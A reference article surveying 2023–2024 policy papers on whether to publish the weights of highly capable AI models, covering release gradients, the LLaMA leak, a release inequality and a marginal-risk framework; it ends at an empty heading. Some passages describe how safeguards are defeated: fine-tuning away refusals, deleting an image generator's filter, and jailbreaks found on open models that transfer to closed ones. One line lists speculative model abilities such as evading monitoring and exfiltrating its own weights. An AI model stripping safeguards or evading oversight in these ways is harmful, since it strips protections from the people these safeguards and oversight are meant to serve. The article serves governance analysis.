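# The 2023–2024 Papers For and Against Open Release of Highly Capable AI Models

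## What was being argued over: model weights, release options and the papers

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. In 2023 and 2024, governance researchers, computer scientists and one large technology company published conflicting answers on whether a developer that has built a very capable foundation model should let anyone download it. One group argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to release that way, at least at first. Others answered that nobody had yet measured how much danger such a release adds, or that its benefits outweigh the danger.

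Governments were considering the same question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point to a US executive order requiring the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and to the partial exemption for open models in the EU's AI Act.

### Weights, fine-tuning and access through an API

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model does its tasks well.

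A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away most of what it paid for in training. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the computing for a leading model of the time cost $10–100 million, and that the finished weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Someone with the weights and the architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure) needs only inference code, the program that runs a trained model, and developers can write that easily. Without the weights, even someone with the training code must repeat the training, which only states, large technology companies and well-funded start-ups could afford for leading models.

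A developer can also let people use a model without releasing the weights. It usually does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can log and filter requests, cap their number and close accounts.

The difference matters most for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Fine-tuning can improve a model's command of a language that its first training covered thinly, but it can also remove the refusals that a developer trained in. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the dataset, but nobody checks what users do once they hold the weights. Seger and colleagues judge that a graduate-level machine learning course teaches enough to remove refusals this way. They report that removing an external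 filter is easier still, and that a user could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Giving a model a dangerous ability that it lacked is harder, since that takes a suitable dataset, computing power and skill. Kapoor and colleagues observe that users can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer sells fine-tuning.

Nobody in the dispute thinks a developer can take back published weights. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing them, but users can keep the copies they have and share them through peer-to-peer networks. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a repaired version, users may keep running the old one, especially if they want to exploit the flaw.

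Developers who release open models also cannot see, by default, how people use their models. Kapoor and colleagues list three places where people run open models: their own machines, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in hosting models. A specialist host knows which models its customers run, so developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts, but they cannot monitor a model on a private computer.

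### Solaiman's gradient of release

Open and closed are the ends of a range. The map of that range which later papers borrowed comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model, though the developer may announce that it exists. DeepMind's Gopher is an example.
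- Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over a period and watches for harm in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.
- Hosted: people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers, as with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and can do little beyond typing a request and reading the result.
- Cloud or API: customers' programs can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
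- Downloadable: people can take the weights away, but the developer holds back other parts, often the training data.
- Fully open: everything is public, training data and documentation included. Solaiman's examples are GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, from a project of more than 1,000 researchers.

More open releases let outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over misuse. More closed releases give the developer more control but concentrate power in a few companies. Solaiman found that large companies had been moving towards closed releases since GPT-2, while language models with fewer than six billion parameters (a parameter is, roughly, one weight) tended to stay open.

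Staged release fits a little awkwardly among the six levels because it is more a schedule than a level. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and is now downloadable. At most levels, the developer also chooses between public access and gated access, which means vetting applicants first. Solaiman doubted that gating works for downloads, because researchers in the same circles share files and the developer cannot see them do it, but she still thought it a useful barrier. She could point to Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI meant to release in stages during 2022. Its weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

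### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Solaiman's paper appeared in February 2023. Later that month, on 24 February, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented a language model of 65 billion parameters as a tool for researchers who lacked the computing infrastructure to work with the biggest systems. Researchers had to apply and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use before downloading the weights, which made LLaMA a gated download in Solaiman's terms. The weights leaked about a week later. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when a torrent (a file for peer-to-peer sharing) of the model appeared on the forum 4chan.

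Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*, described the debate over openness as heating up in the days after the leak. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk before release and what it had done to prevent abuse (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

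On 18 July, Meta (2023) announced a wider release, Llama 2, which was free for research and commercial use. It included the weights of both the basic model and the versions fine-tuned for conversation. Meta argued that open models "can benefit everyone" and that releasing them is also safer, because many outside developers can then test them and find their faults. It also said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came with an acceptable use policy, but Meta could not monitor what people did with their copies.

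### Three definitions of openness

Whether Llama 2 was "open source" depends on the definition. Software is open source if its licence meets ten criteria, one of which forbids discrimination against any group of users or field of use. Llama 2's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and bars people from training other language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, objected to Meta's use of the label. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, would also reserve "open source" for models that meet the ten criteria and call the rest open models. "Open-weight release" covers both kinds, since it means only that anyone can download the weights.

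Seger and colleagues call a model "open source" if at least its architecture and trained weights are publicly available at no cost. Their definition leaves out licence terms because developers can hardly track breaches once the files are public, and a person planning serious harm will not mind breaking a licence.

Kapoor and colleagues define open foundation models as those with widely available weights, a phrase the US executive order also uses. The developer need not publish code or data and may attach conditions of use, even age restrictions, so long as the weights remain widely available. They call the split between open and closed reductive but useful, because many of the alleged risks begin when a developer gives up exclusive control of the weights. In practice their definition and Seger's cover nearly the same models, so the disagreement between the two papers is not about terminology.

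Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, grade the parts of a model separately. They divide the making of a language model into training, evaluation and deployment, list the code and data that each stage needs, and rate every item from 1 (unavailable) to 5 (available without restriction). Licences do count here. A licence earns a point for each of five permissions:

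- research use
- commercial use
- free modification
- copyright in derivative works
- freedom to put derivative works under another licence

Llama 2's licence earns three points, while the research-only terms on the data for OPT, an older Meta model, earn one. The scale is coarse in places, since for data and weights both scores fall in level 3.

Eiras and colleagues graded 40 language models this way and found that weights and inference code were open about as often as they were closed. Fine-tuning data and the code and data for safety tests were mostly closed. A model can therefore be open by the other two definitions while outsiders still lack much of what they would need to check it. The simpler definitions are good enough for someone worried about misuse, because the weights are what matter there, but someone who wants openness for the sake of scrutiny needs the finer scale.

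*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, covers 45 models and adds that the most open ones perform worst on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare models' answers. But the two models it singles out are T5, from 2019, and Pythia, which has at most 12 billion parameters, so age and size must explain a good part of the gap. Llama 3, whose weights Meta had just published, scored 1,210 in the same data, compared with 1,259 for GPT-4.

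### The papers

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a brief for policymakers, made marginal risk central to the defence of openness. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond closed models and existing technology. The brief grew out of a September 2023 workshop, according to its authors' post on AI Snake Oil, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*

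| Date | Work | Authors' affiliations | Kind of document | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Solaiman | Hugging Face | Conference paper | Release is a gradient, and each level trades concentration of power against control of risk |
| July 2023 | Meta | Meta | Company statement | Opening today's models benefits everyone and is safer |
| October 2023 | Seger and colleagues | Centre for the Governance of AI; Cambridge, Oxford, Harvard and others | Working paper | Some highly capable models likely to come soon may be too risky to open-source, at least initially |
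| December 2023 | Bommasani and colleagues | Research centres at Stanford and Princeton, among others | Policy brief | Evidence of marginal risk is limited, and some proposed rules would hit open developers hardest |
| February 2024 | Kapoor and colleagues | Princeton, Stanford, MIT, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla and others | Peer-reviewed position paper | Current research cannot yet establish the marginal risk of open models |
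| April 2024 | Eiras and colleagues | Oxford, Berkeley, MLCommons and others | Peer-reviewed position paper | Developers should responsibly open-source models in the near and medium term |
| May 2024 | Eiras and colleagues | Largely the same | Extended report | Overall, the benefits of open-source generative AI outweigh its risks |

Nine of the brief's ten authors also signed the Kapoor paper, so the two are not independent. The ten later published a peer-reviewed article under the brief's title, *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues), in *Science* in October 2024. Seven of the Kapoor paper's 25 authors worked for organisations, including Meta, that build or host open models or promote open software. These affiliations are worth knowing, though they do not make the paper's argument weaker.

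The claims in the last column are also about different models. Seger and colleagues write about highly capable foundation models, which perform a broad range of cognitive tasks well, often as well as a person or better. They avoid the more common term "frontier models" because a dangerous model stays dangerous after more advanced models appear. They grant that open-sourcing had done substantially more good than harm until then, and that 2023 models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.

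The conference paper by Eiras and colleagues covers only the period before what they call the long term, which begins when a technical advance brings dramatically greater capabilities. Until then, they expect developers to scale up existing methods without radical improvement. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the very next generation of models could bring extreme risks, so the two papers disagree partly about what scaling would do. The extended report supports open release in the long term too, which directly conflicts with the position of Seger's group.

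The two sides also had people in common. Seger and colleagues thank Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of GitHub for comments on their draft, and both co-wrote the Kapoor paper. CSET calls the picture of two camps an oversimplification and gives safety as an example. A person who puts safety first may favour open models because more people can find and fix their flaws, or oppose them because attackers can remove their safeguards.

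Seger and colleagues, a group of 22 authors, state that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim in their paper. The extended report by Eiras and colleagues includes a similar notice.

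## The case for withholding some highly capable models

Seger and colleagues do not object to most open releases, but they argue for withholding some future models. They claim that these models may help people do extreme harm, that open release would make that harm more likely than other forms of access would, and that developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. If either of the first two claims were false, there would be no reason to withhold any model. The third means that withholding a model sacrifices less, so it is justified at a lower level of risk.

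### What coming models might do

Seger and colleagues are concerned about harm on the scale described by Toby Shevlane and co-authors, which is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. A model might contribute by making it easier for non-experts to obtain a known biological weapon, by giving attackers much stronger tools against computer systems, or by producing persuasive disinformation in bulk. Seger and colleagues also list abilities they call more speculative, such as evading monitoring or copying the model's own weights out of the developer's systems.

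They do not estimate how likely any of this is, but they would prepare anyway because progress is fast, nobody can yet verify that a model is safe, and developers have sometimes discovered a model's abilities only after deploying it. They also rely on the judgement of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After testing Claude with biosecurity experts, Anthropic reported that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but that the risk could materialise within two or three years.

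Anthropic had also just published a scale of safety levels. It rated the leading models of 2023 at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine already offers. Level 3 covers models that show low-level autonomy or that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what it would be without language models. Seger and colleagues write mainly about level 3 models, which they thought it prudent to expect soon.

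The misuse half of that definition already contains a comparison, so Seger's group had partly defined its target by marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues later asked for evidence of. The overlap is only partial because Anthropic's baseline is a world without language models, and closed models already exist.

### What changes when the weights are out

Seger and colleagues argue that a developer who tests a model with its safeguards in place cannot count on it behaving the same way after an open release, because people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards unobserved. People may also train the model further, with results that nobody could test beforehand.

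Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used open models to find inputs that defeat safeguards, then found that the method also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude. So a developer that looks only at what its own model can do will underestimate the risk of publishing it. But withholding only the most capable models would not have prevented this, because one of the open models was Vicuna-7B, which is small.

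Cost does little to prevent misuse once a model's weights are released. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while someone who has the weights can run it on rented hardware for about $4 an hour. Serving millions of requests is expensive, but some attacks need very few. For example, someone trying to disrupt critical infrastructure may need the model to find only one serious vulnerability.

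Publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Seger and colleagues concede that publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more, and they argue only tentatively that publishing very capable models will help attackers more.

Advocates of withholding some models are firm that release is permanent, because a developer cannot take back published weights. *Deployment Corrections*, an incident-response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how a developer can restrict a model after something goes wrong. It covers only models that people reach through an interface such as an API, because developers could hardly enforce the same restrictions on open ones.

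### Flaws that spread downstream

Most people who build on an open model mean no harm, and the argument about unfixed flaws is mainly about them. They may use the model for a task that nobody assessed it for, fine-tune it, or connect it to other software. AutoGPT, for example, is a program that automatically sends follow-up requests to OpenAI's models, so a user can give it a larger goal instead of asking one question at a time. The original model's faults carry over into whatever people build. The result may give biased answers or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. Fine-tuning can also bring back a fault the developer had fixed, or create a new one.

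A developer that publishes a repaired version of a model depends on everybody downstream to adopt it. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that people who build on open-source code fail to install patches more often than not, even when the licence requires it. Some do not know that a patch exists, and others find that the new version is incompatible with the rest of their system. Seger and colleagues expect the same problem with foundation models, which people will probably build into a much wider range of products than any one piece of software.

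Users also often have less reason to install a safety update to a foundation model than an ordinary software patch. A patch usually benefits the person who installs it, by improving the program or closing a security hole that exposed them to attack, but a safety update often removes abilities that some users want. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who make nude art with an image generator, who would have a reason to keep the old version if an update blocked such pictures. Seger and colleagues add that users will sometimes also have a reason not to disclose a flaw they have found.

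Users have less motive to install a safety update because it mostly protects other people. This weakens a standard argument for openness, that many users will find and report faults. Users are likely to report a fault that gets in their way, but they have much less reason to report one that gives them something they like.

How much the problem matters depends partly on how quickly people switch models for other reasons. If a developer puts its safety fixes into a successor that is also faster and more accurate, most ordinary users will switch without caring about the fixes. That would help with careless users but not with determined ones, who can keep the old copy. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace the old version for all its customers without their cooperation.

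### Getting the benefits another way

Seger and colleagues examine three claimed benefits of openness: outsiders can inspect models, progress speeds up, and control over AI spreads beyond a few companies. For each benefit, they ask how far opening a highly capable model would achieve it and what else could.

They think openness brings less benefit as models grow. The benefit is largest for what they call integration, the discovery of new uses for a model, because publishing the weights lets many more people experiment with it. It is smaller for research that extends what the best models can do, because few organisations outside the leading companies have the money, data and staff for it. They also doubt that speeding up this research is a benefit unless it brings more good than added risk. Safety researchers outside the companies would gain from access to the weights, but they sometimes lack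 the computing power to run the largest models.

This last point, that the cost of running a model limits what researchers can gain, is in tension with Seger and colleagues' argument that running a finished model is so cheap that cost hardly protects anyone from misuse. Both can be true to a degree, because an attacker may need a handful of answers while a researcher may need thousands of runs and repeated fine-tuning. But the cheaper the largest models are to run, the more researchers would benefit from having the weights, so Seger and colleagues cannot treat low costs only as a risk.

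They suggest alternatives including staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and public participation in decisions about AI. They acknowledge that these methods have shortcomings and may not provide all the benefits of releasing the weights.

### The five recommendations

The recommendations, in their order and with the main reasoning behind each, are:

1. Both developers and governments should accept that publishing certain highly capable models will be too dangerous, at least at first. If a developer finds that a model poses significant threats and that the benefits of publishing it do not outweigh them, it should by default release the model in some other way. Open release may become safe later, as safety mechanisms improve and society becomes more resilient.
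2. Developers should base the decision on rigorous risk assessments, which must cover what other people could turn the model into. Outside testers therefore need to be able to fine-tune it before release. Where safeguards would be easy to remove, it is often better to build a model that lacks the worrying ability. Stability AI took this course with later versions of Stable Diffusion, when it removed inappropriate content from the training data.
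3. Developers should consider alternatives that capture some of the same benefits with less risk. They should begin by asking why they want to publish the weights in the first place.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should together write fine-grained standards for releasing each component of a model. To do so they need to know what people can do with different combinations of weights, code and data.
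5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, because developers may not do this voluntarily. A developer might, for instance, pick an outside assessor that it expects to be friendly. The legal options run from liability to licensing, and Seger and colleagues do not recommend a particular mix.

### The release rule as an inequality

Seger and colleagues give their rule in words. It is easier to test as an inequality, and the formulation that follows is this reference's own. A developer should release a model openly only if

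B(open) − B(alt) > R(open) − R(alt)

B is the expected benefit to society, and R is the expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. "Alt" is the best alternative to open release, for example staged access through an API. The left side is the added benefit of open release over that alternative, and the right side is the added risk. Benefits and harms that would also have come from API access therefore don't count for or against open release.

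The following numbers are invented, in millions of dollars, for a modest model and a very capable one.

| | Modest model | Very capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if open | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benefit through the API | 60 | 800 |
| Benefit gained by opening | 40 | 200 |
| Expected harm if open | 12 | 600 |
| Expected harm through the API | 4 | 100 |
| Risk added by opening | 8 | 500 |
| Decision | Release openly | Withhold the weights |

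The harm figures for the very capable model are based on a possible disaster that would cost $20 billion. The disaster has a 3% chance of happening if the developer publishes the weights and a 0.5% chance if it keeps them behind an API.

The inequality favors offering the very capable model through an API over publishing it, because the API provides most of the same benefit at a sixth of the risk. This leaves a net benefit of 700 instead of 400. A developer that compared only the benefit of publishing, 1,000, with the harm, 600, would still publish the model.

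Small changes in the estimates reverse the decision. If the probability of disaster after an open release is 1% instead of 3%, the added risk falls from 500 to 100, and the developer should publish. It should also publish if the API can deliver only 400 of the 1,000 in benefits. People who accept the rule can therefore still disagree about most releases. In 2023, nobody had evidence that could distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance.

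The risk that remains when a model is withheld deserves as much attention as the risk of releasing it openly. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that people also misuse models through APIs, and they expect weights to leak often, as LLaMA's did. If a leak is nearly certain, the two risks are nearly equal and withholding achieves little.

Withholding a model also does less to limit the spread of its abilities if another developer is about to publish an equally capable one. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. If costs keep falling like that, withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities but does not prevent it. This is more consistent with the phrase "at least not initially" than with a permanent refusal to release.

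### What irreversibility adds

The inequality leaves out time. A developer that withholds its model can still publish it next year, but publication is irreversible. Another invented example, again in millions of dollars, shows why this matters.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would be dangerous if anyone could download it. If the model is harmless, open release is worth 200 more than an API over the model's lifetime. If it is dangerous, open release is worth 1,500 less. Publishing now is therefore worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,500 = 30 more than the API in expectation, so the inequality favours publishing.

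But the developer could also offer the model through an API for a year and find out whether it is harmful. Waiting loses a fifth of the gain from openness, leaving 160. The developer then publishes only if the model is harmless, so the expected value is 0.9 × 160 = 144. This is much better than publishing now, even though publishing now passed the test.

If the developer could recall published weights, it would publish immediately and withdraw a dangerous model after a year, limiting the loss to perhaps a fifth. The expected value would be 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 300 = 150, slightly more than that of waiting. So in this example the developer should wait only because it cannot take the weights back.

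This reasoning supports holding a model back at first, and it can persuade even a developer that thinks its model is probably fine. But the developer must learn something useful during the wait, or it loses a year of benefits for nothing. Seger and colleagues suggest learning from a staged release. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards to contain harm, that is a solid sign that open release would lead to misuse, because people with the weights could easily get around those safeguards. A smooth staged release is less informative, because API customers can't alter the weights as freely as people could after an open release.

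### An assumption without a prediction

Seger and colleagues advise developers and policymakers to assume that the next generation of foundation models could be capable enough to cause extreme harm. But in a footnote to their first recommendation, they claim only that developers must assess the risks and be willing to keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits. They make no prediction about how risky the next generation will be.

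The two statements are compatible, since people can guard against a danger without predicting it, but they lead to different policies. A developer that assumes its next model could be dangerous will withhold it until tests clear it, while one that doesn't make this assumption will test the model and withhold it only if the tests find a threat. The recommendation follows the second, more permissive policy, since it makes withholding the default only after a developer has found significant threats.

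Elsewhere Seger and colleagues come closer to forecasting. They expect level 3 models to begin to appear in the near future, and they expect that some future models should not be open-sourced. The fairest reading is probably that they predict dangerous models without saying which generation will bring them. (Readers who consult the introduction should know that one sentence there reverses the argument by mistake: it has the benefits of open-sourcing outweighing the costs as the risks become severe.)

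They also grant that openness has so far done more good than harm, and supporters of open release can reasonably cite that record. One reason to give it less weight is that it comes from ordinary software and less capable models, so it is weak evidence about a model that can do something none of the earlier ones could.

That answer is incomplete, because models become more useful as well as more dangerous as their capability grows, and Seger and colleagues do not estimate which increases faster. Their conclusion that the risks outweigh the benefits therefore depends on openness itself adding less and less benefit, either because outsiders cannot make full use of the largest models or because restricted access serves nearly as well. Much of the argument depends on the claim about restricted access, which concerns institutions and access arrangements that hardly existed in 2023.

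### Whether the conclusion goes beyond "assess first"

Seger and colleagues sum up their approach as "make open-source decisions with care", and they remark that people already seem to accept the need for a risk assessment before release. Their other recommendations are more open to dispute. They say a developer should test what others could turn its model into, and should compare open release with the best alternative instead of with no release at all. They argue that thin evidence is a reason to wait, because a published model can't be withdrawn. They also want governments to be able to enforce some of these steps.

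"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" (2023) does not set a threshold for withholding a model. Its examples are models that can materially assist the development of biological or chemical weapons, enable successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, or manipulate people very effectively, but it does not specify what test results would show that a model has one of these abilities. "Materially assist" also needs a baseline. Two developers could run the same tests, compare the results with different baselines and reach opposite decisions in good faith.

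### Early reactions

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, civil society groups and academic organisations, soon gave similar advice in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which it released for public comment in October 2023. It recommended staged releases and restricted access for frontier models until developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards.

In *Propaganda or Science*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) checked every citation that Seger and colleagues gave for the claim that language models could help people make biological weapons. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model provides information people could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them from making such weapons. None of the cited experiments compared people using a model with people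 using a search engine. Anthropic's statements came closest to supporting the claim, but the company had not published the data behind them. 1a3orn concluded that the citations gave an illusion of evidence and that Seger and colleagues had vastly misrepresented what was known.

1a3orn also wrongly described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. A commenter pointed out the error and quoted the footnote that disclaims predictions. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that Seger and colleagues describe the dangers of models that may be a long way off while calling for policy action soon. This is the same tension as the one between the assumption and the footnote, and 1a3orn had reason to raise it.

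One of Seger's co-authors joined the discussion and accepted the criticism of the biological-risk literature they had cited and of how strongly they had put their case. The criticism weakens the conclusion less than the post's title suggests, because Seger and colleagues had already conceded that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. Missing evidence about those models therefore does not refute their argument, but it leaves their forecast about later models resting largely on the trend in capabilities and on Anthropic's judgement.

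1a3orn also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, might have paid for the answers it wanted. It had supported several of the cited researchers as well as the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Seger and several of her co-authors worked. A commenter at another organisation with Open Philanthropy funding replied that the funder had almost never asked for specific projects there. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that found AI unimportant to biological risk.

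In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, freedomandutility (2023) agreed that policy papers were overconfident and called for better experiments on future models. The post appeared on 2 November, about a month after Seger and colleagues published.

Two objections in the LessWrong discussion apply beyond biology. One commenter found it very unclear which future models people in AI safety would ever allow developers to publish, and thought this uncertainty explained much of the resistance from supporters of open weights. A threshold would have helped to answer that worry. The other objection is to temporary restrictions. A commenter argued that regulators are averse to risk and rules tend to tighten over time, so a limit meant to hold only "initially" will probably stay. Seger and colleagues describe what could make a model safe to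 publish later, but they give no date or procedure for lifting a government restriction.

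## The case for measuring marginal risk before restricting openness

1a3orn had complained that Seger and colleagues cited no experiment comparing people who use a language model with people who use a search engine. In a December 2023 policy brief, Bommasani and colleagues, a group of academics mostly at Stanford and Princeton, wanted that kind of comparison for every way of misusing an open model. They argued that policymakers considering restrictions on open models need to know the marginal risk of these models, and they called the evidence on it "quite limited". They concluded that policymakers would need more rigorous analysis to justify intervening, not that open models pose no risk.

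Two months later, in a position paper published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for meeting this demand. They began with how open models differ from closed ones and derived both the benefits and the risks from those differences.

### Five properties and the benefits they bring

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties of open models:

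1. Broader access. Almost anyone can get the weights, because developers can hardly enforce limits on who downloads them. Users still need some expertise and computing power.
2. Greater customisability. Users can fine-tune the model, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware or cut parts out of it. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but on their own terms and usually at a higher cost.
3. Local use. A hospital or a bank can run and adapt the model on its own machines, so it need not send confidential data to the developer.
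4. No recall of copies that people already have.
5. Weak monitoring of what people do with the model.

Most of the benefits of open release come from access, customisation and local use, and most of the risks come from the lack of recall and monitoring. Customisation also brings some risk, since people can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals.

Kapoor and colleagues derive five benefits from these properties and attach caveats to four of them. The exception is that openness lets more people decide what a model may do. A closed developer makes that decision alone, and Kapoor and colleagues think this will matter more as people get more of their information through models, as they already do through social media platforms. But this benefit needs a caveat too, because openness also lets someone fine-tune an image generator to make fake nudes of a classmate.

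Openness should also help innovation, because companies can adapt a model to large private datasets without sharing the data. But open developers generally do not see the user feedback and logs that closed developers use to improve their products. Heavy customisation also splits users among many versions, which weakens economies of scale.

Several kinds of research require a model's weights. Scientists also need a model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, but closed developers regularly retire models. Safety filters can also interfere with research. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who used models without filters to simulate human behavior, including toxic speech, because most closed models would have suppressed such output. Some research requires more than the weights. For example, testing whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data requires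 access to that data.

The benefit of transparency has a similar limit. Outsiders can examine an open model more closely, but they may not do so, and they cannot learn from the weights about working conditions at the developer's suppliers or the model's effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues report that major open developers scored on average 20 percentage points higher than closed ones on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which several of these researchers had helped to compile.

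Finally, open models may make the market less concentrated and reduce the risk that one flaw affects many products. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that caused serious security problems because so much of the world depended on the same processors. They acknowledge that few can afford to train such models (the Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million in rented computing) and that openness is unlikely to weaken the market power of the companies that supply chips and computing.

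They also describe the economic benefits as theoretical and largely undocumented, and they ask competition regulators to measure them. So by their account, the benefits of openness are measured little better than the risks. That is a fair reason to call for research on both, but it does not by itself tell a policymaker whether to restrict open release in the meantime.

### Where the bottlenecks are

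Bommasani and colleagues argue repeatedly, across the main kinds of misuse, that producing text is not what limits the harm. A propagandist, for example, can already write falsehoods but has trouble getting people to see them. They therefore argue that policymakers should look first to the online platforms that control how widely messages spread. They knew of no empirical evidence that open models had made societies more susceptible to disinformation.

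They reason similarly about spear phishing, or scam emails tailored to a particular person. The text of such an email is usually harmless, they argue, and the damage comes from the accompanying malware, which email filters, browsers and operating systems already try to stop. They make comparable arguments about biological weapons, which require laboratory work as well as information, and about cyberattacks, where defenders also gain new tools.

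Voice cloning fits this pattern less well. Software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and scammers have used it to pose as a victim's relative and ask for money. Bommasani and colleagues think it unclear whether these scams work better than traditional ones, which lead to tens of thousands of reports to the US Federal Trade Commission each year. They grant that closed providers can deter some scams by requiring a credit card and tracing recordings to the customers who made them. But their account of spear phishing covers only part of the problem, because filters for malicious software don't help a victim who is persuaded, by a call or an email, to hand over money.

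These arguments are plausible, but they identify where a bottleneck probably lies without measuring how much risk open models add. The brief can show that others have not established a large marginal risk, but it does not establish that the risk is small, and Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### The six steps, applied to intimate imagery

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which analysts write down who might attack a system, how they would do it and what stands in their way. They apply it to automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where they judge the current marginal risk to be low, and to digitally altered intimate images that people make of others without consent. The second case shows how the six steps work when there is a real problem to find:

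1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the people responsible are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long made such pictures with Photoshop, and face-swapping tools became popular in the decade before the paper. One Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Some perpetrators use the images for extortion.
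3. Describe the existing defences. The older software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely, so efforts to limit it are unlikely to be enough. Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the result, people without technical skill can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed developers can enforce safeguards against such requests, but users easily get around the safeguards on open models. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents, including one in 2023 whose victims were teenage girls in a Spanish town.
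5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible and warranted to crack down on models tailored to this purpose and on the images themselves. They are unsure how well new laws would work, because people can share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels.
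6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released. Moderation by large platforms may also leave the problem on smaller sites and the dark web.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk here and that defending against it looks hard, so the framework can count against open models. It also helps identify which models create the risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that people make these images with generators that take far less computing to train than large language models, so licensing only the models trained with the most computing would miss these generators.

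In this example, clear evidence also came only after it was too late to withhold Stable Diffusion. Most of the evidence in step 4 is about images that people made after open generators became available. Before Stability AI released the model in August 2022, an assessor could have pointed to Photoshop, face-swapping and the Telegram bot as good grounds for predicting trouble, but not as evidence that open image generators caused any.

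Kapoor and colleagues leave some room for prediction by asking researchers who rely on speculative threats to explain why their findings would still apply to real ones. They do not say how good that explanation must be before a developer should act on it, which is where someone deciding about an unreleased model most needs guidance.

### Seven studies against the framework

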